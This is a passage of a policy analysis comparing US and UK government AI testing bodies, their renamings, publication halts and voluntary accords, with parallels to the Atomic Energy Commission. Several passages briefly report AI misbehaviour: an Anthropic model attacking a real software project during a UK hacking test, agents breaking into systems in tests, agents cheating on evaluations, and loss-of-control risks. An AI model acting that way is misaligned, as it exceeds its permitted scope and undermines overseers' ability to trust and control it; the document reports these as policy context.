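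None of this contradicted the text of the June order. The order's ban on licensing applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the directive as an escalation. In practice, the administration had used a trade law to recall a product, which is more than Biden's order allowed Commerce to do to an American developer.

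It was also faster than anything in the AEC's licensing system, and much less open. When the AEC approved the Fermi reactor, opponents could eventually read the safety committee's letter, demand a hearing and challenge the agency's written findings in court. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening, and there was no published standard for how serious a flaw had to be before the government would act, or for what would satisfy it afterwards. The company has since proposed scoring such flaws by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easily people can find them.

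The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Outsiders therefore had some reason to wonder whether security was the government's only motive. But OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request that same month, which suggests that officials' worries were not confined to Anthropic.

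### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the testing framework in early August, roughly on Trump's 60-day schedule. They showed it to selected companies and kept it from everyone else, as Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The AEC had treated its 1965 accident study the same way. The June order classified the hacking benchmark, which is reasonable because a published test would tell attackers what the government was looking for, but it did not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone.

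Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, developers are supposed to keep the model in a secure setting, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is in charge. The officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

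The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That spares a part of the industry with many small developers and academic users. It also exempts the models that a government can control least after release. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so Lutnick could not have done to an open model what he did to Fable.

The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers complained of being shut out, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Nobody outside the room knew how the government would choose the trusted partners. A company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage as well as a chance to fix its software.

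### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. The auditors' job includes checking that models do not break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.

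That last item matters because it covers what a model might do without being asked, not just what people might do with it. Biden's order had covered this danger, but the June order had left it out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. At the same event, he backed the rapid building of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so a single meeting again served both promotion and safety.

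Biden had also started with voluntary safety commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 seven weeks later. Trump's accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time, but it sets no date. Three years after the first commitments, federal policy on developers again relied on voluntary promises, though models had become far more capable.

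### The case for and against the rescission

Supporters of the rescission can reasonably argue on legal grounds that if the country needs a standing system for monitoring a civilian industry, Congress should vote for one. Biden built his under the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence. A reporting duty can also grow. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would have caught smaller companies over time, and officials who receive reports on dangerous models will eventually want the power to act on them. Large companies can afford to comply and may like rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, a worry the AEC's critics would recognise.

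The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because Biden's order did not delay anything. A country in a technological race has good reason to avoid delay, and a 90-day review might well have hurt American companies. But the order only asked a handful of very rich developers to send the government information that most of them already had, including the results of tests they were already running. Filing those reports took staff time and meant trusting officials with trade secrets, but it is hard to see how that could have paralysed an industry.

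The main argument against the rescission is that the government gave up a reliable source of warning and got little in return. A voluntary scheme works as long as developers want good relations with Washington, but it fails with a company that has something to hide. Within a year and a half, Trump's officials wanted much of the same information. This supports the argument better than complaints from Biden's supporters do, because Trump's officials had strong political reasons to leave the subject alone.

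The Fable episode offers only limited support for this argument. Anthropic had given the government access to Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, though no law required it, and the two sides still ended up in a confrontation. More reporting would probably not have prevented it. They lacked an agreed rule for deciding when a flaw is serious enough to stop a release, and Biden's order did not contain one either. Anthropic now says it wants such rules written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer.

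Keeping the 2023 order would have guaranteed little. Its permanent reporting rule was unfinished, companies could have challenged it in court, and any later president could have dropped it. A successor could also revoke the June 2026 order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

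## The US AI Safety Institute and its two new names

The federal body that tests frontier models has outlasted the executive order that prompted it. On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety.

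Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo created the institute on Biden's instructions, without a vote in Congress, so her successors could redirect, rename or close it without changing a law. Under Howard Lutnick, who took over the department in 2025, it has been renamed twice, also without a vote.

### A testing body inside a measurement agency

NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement, standards and technology. The institute, like the AEC's safety staff, therefore began inside an agency that was supposed to promote industry. But the AEC paid for particular reactors and wanted them to run, while NIST had no AI models to defend. NIST's measurements help companies because buyers trust them, and that trust would be lost if NIST adjusted its results to please a manufacturer. NIST therefore had its own interest in being honest about AI,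 but it had no legal duty to protect the public from it.

The institute's broad founding agenda included safety standards and testing, authenticating AI-generated content, reducing discrimination by algorithms and protecting privacy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). NIST (2023) also invited outsiders to join a consortium to develop ways to test AI, and called the consortium a core element of the institute. A year later the consortium had about 280 members, by the U.S. Department of Commerce's count. Both the consortium and the institute have since dropped "safety" from their names.

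In May 2024 the institute published a strategy with three goals. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) lists them as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting the organisations that coordinate them. The institute's remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

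The strategy also made a case for safety that had little to do with preventing harm: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, repeated the line to NIST's outside advisers that June. The argument gave companies and sceptical members of Congress a reason to support the institute, but it works only when testing makes people trust a product more. A test that finds a serious danger may slow adoption, and an official who values safety only for the trust it brings could protect that trust by withholding the result.

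Kelly's formal mission statement avoided this problem because it was about adopting safety research, not AI. According to her slides, which NIST (2024) published, the mission was to advance the science of AI safety and the "implementation and adoption of that science".

She also planned to give the government its own ability to test frontier models. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Late that year it published its first results, from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran jointly with its British counterpart. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology and hacking, among other areas.

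### The mandate of June 2025

Trump's officials at first planned a name that kept the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the change was days away and that an early draft of the announcement gave the agency largely the same responsibilities. By then, the institute had narrowly avoided large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team.

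On 3 June 2025 Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute never had the power to limit anyone.

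A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, Lutnick had spoken more warmly about the institute's work, and he described the new center's role in terms that also fit the old institute fairly well. He said people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

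The changes are easier to see when the founding documents and the 2025 statement are side by side.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and get it adopted | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
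| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | Safety and trustworthiness | Security |
| Discrimination, privacy, authenticating content | Included | Absent |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a founding task | Compare them with American ones, track their adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence |
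| Work abroad | Cooperate with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure US "dominance" of standards |

The testing programme continued almost unchanged, so little had been lost for someone mainly worried about AI-assisted weapons. CAISI could still sign voluntary agreements, test models for dangerous abilities and call on experts from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

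The new text dropped individual rights, discrimination and privacy, a clear narrowing to security. It also covered dangers from the model itself less fully. CAISI's list of examples omits evasion of human control, which Biden's order had covered. Lutnick's introduction did mention vulnerabilities in American systems, but the one task concerned with "covert, malicious behavior" covers only adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its operators.

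The most important addition was the instruction to oppose unnecessary foreign regulation. If CAISI found that an American model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a European government cited the finding in a bill requiring stronger safeguards, the same small office would have to decide whether to lobby against a bill based on its own evidence. It could conclude that the rule was necessary, but its staff would know before publishing anything that a strong warning might make it harder to oppose foreign rules. The AEC had a similar problem in 1965, when frightening accident figures threatened the industry it was trying to build up.

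Lutnick also said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The 2025 mandate therefore shifts the institute toward promotion as well as narrowing its work, which gives it a version of the AEC's dual mandate. The version is modest because CAISI licenses nothing. A conflict of interest could lead a licensing agency to approve a dangerous plant, but it could mainly lead a tester to mislead people or fail to warn them.

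Reactions at the time were divided. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw national priorities shifting from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all."

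Carson was right about the tests and Carvao about the stated purpose. For almost a year the tests seemed to matter more.

### More than forty evaluations, and two directors

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced that month's agreements with three more developers. The total may include some tests done after release, because the agreements cover testing both before and after release. Even so, it is a large number for an office that had published its first results about eighteen months earlier.

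The announcement also said that developers often handed over versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that the testers could see everything the models were able to do, including tasks the safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

NIST said, however, that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither source explains which terms changed.

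The announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website within a week. On 11 May its link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained why. The deletion hid little, because the text survives in the copy that NIST e-mailed to subscribers, but it was an early sign that someone in the administration was uneasy about publicity for the tests.

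CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

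The Commerce Department gave a blander account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. By that account, Burns was still being brought on board when the department picked someone else.

Putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing models from Anthropic and its competitors creates a conflict of interest, which is a reasonable objection to the appointment. But the conflict was obvious before he was hired, and officials usually handle such conflicts by staying out of decisions about a former employer. AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so a rule against hiring from them would leave few candidates. Independent experts were also scarce in nuclear power in the 1950s.

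His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. When Fall resigned in July after three months, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

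### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out Trump's 2 June order on testing for hacking ability. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

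The reported reason was concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold details an attacker could use, but a weaker reason to withhold everything, because testers can publish how capable a model is, or how its safeguards compare with a competitor's, without those details. The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 did roughly that.

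Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. The June order had left Commerce with only a consulting role in the new classified tests. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. That group may have had its own reasons to stop CAISI from publishing competing results.

One of the clearest objections came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released by his office, reprints the letter. His argument was mostly about competition with China. He wrote that published tests help American developers improve their models, and that CAISI, in its earlier work on the Chinese company DeepSeek, had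 warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. A politician who wants AI to advance quickly can therefore still want the government to publish its tests, so promoting AI does not automatically lead to secrecy.

Then, on 17 July, CAISI published a report. Its subject was GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month before with weights that anyone could download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) summarises the findings:

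- GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then about six months old.
- Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.
- Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattack tools, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.
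- It seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models, though anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

This seems to contradict the Associated Press, which reported on 8 November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. If the AP meant that nothing had appeared since the June order, it was wrong. But the reported instruction is consistent with the July report if the halt did not apply to Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the halt as covering "leading AI models", which may not include a Chinese model several months behind the American ones. Officials might also have approved the GLM-5.2 report as an exception. No public document shows which of these happened.

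The AP's account holds up better for the months after July. In early August the administration finished the testing framework required by the June order, so a pause meant to last while agencies put the order into effect should have been ending. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. The institute had not resumed them by late November, when the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only item listed under "News and Updates" on its home page.

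The institute stopped publishing on leading American models in June and appears to have published no model assessments after July. The period in between matters because a tester that reports the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones gives readers a lopsided picture, even if everything it publishes is true. Someone choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American model would find a 21-page government document on GLM-5.2 but nothing comparable on the latest American models.

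There is an innocent explanation for some of this imbalance. CAISI gets unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, often with their safeguards removed, and companies might stop supplying them if it published embarrassing results. Z.ai had put GLM-5.2 on the internet, so CAISI could test it without anyone's cooperation. CAISI also assessed the model fairly, reporting that it resisted attacks better than its Chinese rivals did. But the innocent explanation also applied before June, when CAISI still published on American models.

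### "Super Intelligence"

The institute got its second new name because Trump disliked the word "artificial". At the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he complained that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces how the complaint became policy. Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, and in September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social to vote on alternatives. On 22 September 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now use "Super Intelligence".

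A week later he signed an executive order requiring the executive branch to use the new term, or "SI", as far as the law allows. Agencies also may not "acknowledge" the old term wherever the order applies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of a new era.

The legal effect is small. SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Kratsios had sixty days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

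A less obvious problem with the change of vocabulary is that a federal scientist who wants to warn that superintelligence may be near now has to find another word for it. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and many of the gravest warnings about AI are about that kind of system. The statutory definition, however, covers almost any machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including a spam filter.

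The order is also openly promotional. In the passage that sets the policy, Trump says the government's terminology should reflect the "limitless opportunities" these technologies create, and that the new term better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." He doesn't mention danger there. An agency whose job includes finding dangers in the technology must now describe it with a term the president chose to promote it.

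Under the new terminology, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name also puts "innovation" before "standards", reversing the 2025 order, and adds a verb, so the centre is now supposed to advance innovation.

The second renaming barely changed the institute's duties, whereas the first came with a real change of mandate. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to a particular NIST laboratory. It still includes biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the instruction to oppose foreign regulation. The page also links to a research post about AI agents that cheat on their evaluations, a typical subject for an AI safety institute.

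### Closer to the White House

Who would run the institute mattered more than its name. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months earlier. White House involvement would then have begun around April, when Burns lost his job and two months before Cairncross helped to halt publication.

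A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where officials made decisions about AI. This is plausible, because the August framework divides testing among several agencies, and experts in a Commerce laboratory may hear about a decision only after the White House has made it.

Two former officials told the AP that the arrangement was still informal in November. They wanted anonymity to protect current staff from retaliation, which suggests they thought not everyone inside was happy about it.

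The institute's budget has not grown with its importance. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The AEC's regulatory division, which senators considered too weak, had $54 million in 1974, before adjusting for inflation. The figures are not strictly comparable because that division also had to license and inspect reactors, but $10 million is very little for a body that tests the products of some of the world's richest companies. One of those companies, OpenAI, has asked for the institute to have more money and support.

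The institute has kept its main tasks through two renamings, and on a favourable reading it has also gained influence. It added three large developers to its agreements in May and examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable in June, when the company badly needed the government's approval. Its senior staff may now be able to warn the president's advisers directly about a model. A private warning that stops a dangerous release does more good than a public report that officials ignore. Some people who spoke to the AP thought the White House connection might also bring more money.

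On an unfavourable reading, the institute gained access by giving up its independence. The White House removed a director, reportedly because of where he had worked. One of the two officials who now oversee its senior staff helped stop its reports, and the other, Kratsios, helped write the AI Action Plan, whose stated aim is American dominance of the technology. The AEC's 1961 reorganisation at least moved its regulatory staff away from the general manager, whereas CAISSI's staff are moving closer to the officials responsible for keeping the United States ahead. Critics told the AP that the institute's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

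There is good evidence that officials muted the institute, at least on American models, whether for the industry's sake or for security. Nobody has produced evidence that they altered a finding. The claim that the institute gained influence is harder to assess, because a private warning would leave no public trace whether it worked or the president's advisers ignored it. That influence also depends on who holds power at the White House. An institute that publishes can still reach Congress, customers and foreign governments after the president's advisers stop listening, but CAISSI has largely lost that option since the summer.

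## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Unlike CAISI, the British institute still publishes findings about American models. It began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in the spring of 2023 with £100 million. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chairman in June. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. It gave up its promotional work but stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also responsible for helping the technology industry grow.

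Labour won the general election of July 2024. Seven months later its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference.

### The Munich announcement

The new name took effect on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the AI Security Institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

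Kyle defended this last point in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's staff were scientists and should not decide what counted as discrimination. He told them to test models from any country, open or closed, but said the government would share the results with allies, not the public. He also assured companies that testing was not a "blocker to innovation".

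In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific discovery. A new government unit called Sovereign AI had negotiated it. According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the deal was not exclusive and neither side mentioned financial terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the press release to look for ways its Claude models could help government agencies and to keep working with the institute on testing.

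The government was therefore becoming a partner of a company whose models it also tested. The tie was much looser than the AEC's sponsorship of the Fermi reactor, since the institute had not negotiated the Anthropic deal and did not issue permits. But Kyle was responsible for both the institute and the new unit, and he wanted more such deals, so a damaging test result could have been awkward for him.

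Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the AI industry, raised this problem of independence. She took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier models. Khlaaf (2025) was glad that the AI Security Institute might examine the dangers, such as adversaries extracting sensitive data from a model. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead evaluators to declare these systems safe too early, and that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

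The government had a better answer to critics worried about bias. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other parts of his department were handling bias, for instance by funding technical remedies for discrimination. His letter did not address independence from industry. His statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the testing as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with AI companies. Khlaaf's demand would have been hard to meet in any case, because the institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

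### Did the work change?

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release. Hogarth, still the institute's chairman, added that its focus had been on security from the start.

That was not quite right, because the 2023 founding paper had included social harms among the subjects of the first tests. Meyer points out that the institute had looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed.

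A parliamentary inquiry later found gaps of the kind Birtwistle feared. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a government that concentrated on growth while taking some steps on national security, and a "patchy and confused" set of laws against discrimination and other harms. But it's not clear that the old institute would have filled those gaps. One of the committee's examples was prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and laboratory tests of chatbots reveal little about such software. The institute also didn't drop social questions altogether. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a large study, co-written by institute researchers, of how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

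Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that escapes human control. Kyle has kept his promise on this point. He said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that his scientists wanted to understand how it might happen. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic backed the fund, so the institute was again working with a company it tested. That October, Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the remit still included "risks from autonomous systems" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

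By late 2026, the institute's most prominent warning was about loss of control. On 29 November it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to senior MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

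Burnham had the whole letter published that afternoon. In 1956, by contrast, the AEC asked Congress to keep its safety committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor confidential. Britain deserves credit for being more open, but the letter was also useful to Burnham, who planned to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. How the institute handles a finding that embarrasses someone it needs would be a better test of it.

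It faced such a test in October 2026, when it reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's own hacking tests. The report was unwelcome to Anthropic, which lends the institute its unreleased models and had signed the agreement with the government the year before. It also embarrassed the institute, whose staff had set up the hacking test. The institute's decision to publish it anyway is the best evidence that the new name has not made the institute protective of developers. Kyle's statement in Munich that people could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested is weaker evidence, because he did not name any model.

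The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the institute had also grown, from a taskforce that started with almost nothing to more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and making testing software that safety groups around the world use.

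The institute's yearly budget is around $80 million. The government added £120 million ($161 million) in the October 2026 Budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of funding at the current rate, although the government may spread it over longer. The increase was part of a package also meant to "scale up home grown AI firms", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Burnham's office later gave a combined figure of £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, which does not show how much the government spends on looking for dangers in AI models.

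### Seventeen days without new models

The institute's access to unreleased models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but they conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

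Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep the arrangement going. They had talked at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. By 12 October the institute was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The companies had been legally free to hold back their models because no British law required them to share any.

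### The AI bill that did not arrive

Labour had promised such a law. In its 2024 manifesto, quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, the party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2024, while still in opposition, Kyle had said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new government repeated the aim of regulating these developers but gave no details.

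A year later the government gave a different answer. In *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) told an MP who had asked about statutory powers for the institute that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd gave much the same answer in October to a question about binding functions. This approach makes sense for most AI products, since a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI laboratory does. But it doesn't help much with a frontier model before release, when nobody is using the model yet and its developer may be abroad.

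The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, Jones (2026) reported in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The government put AI measures into other legislation instead. One example, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), was a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

Ministers sounded tougher that autumn, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into systems during tests. Narayan (2026) kept the "full range of potential interventions under consideration" in a letter of 23 September to the MP Liam Byrne. Three weeks later, in a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes him telling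 developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

He had no legal power to make them obey. The closest legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen these rules against loss of control and how to get near misses reported. These changes might help a hospital survive an attack by an AI agent, but they would not provide for inspecting the model before its release.

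*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reports and any power to halt a release. The MPs praised the institute but pointed out that nobody has to act when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Twelve days later Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but he did not announce an AI bill.

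As of early December 2026, the institute still has no statutory basis and no right to see a model or delay its release. A future government could close it or change its remit without an Act of Parliament.

### Promotion, security or a more acceptable name

Some evidence suggests that Britain turned its safety institute towards promoting AI. The government presented the renaming as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but it still shares a department with staff who promote the use of AI.

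Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credits her with building the institute and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. An adviser who understands the dangers of frontier models is valuable to a prime minister, and nobody has shown that her second job affected a test. Still, she helped promote the AI industry while helping lead the institute that tests its models, a conflict like the one Congress had tried to remove from the AEC.

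The institute's promotional role may grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help set requirements for these companies and support government purchasing from them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen its mandate first. This role would give the institute a stake in the success of particular firms, though those firms would sell testing rather than AI models.

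The institute's remit, unlike CAISI's from June 2025, does not include promoting AI or fighting foreign regulation. In the founding paper, the government already hoped that testing would increase public confidence in AI and therefore its use. The pressure to promote AI comes from the people and offices around the institute, and so far it has not visibly changed what the institute reports.

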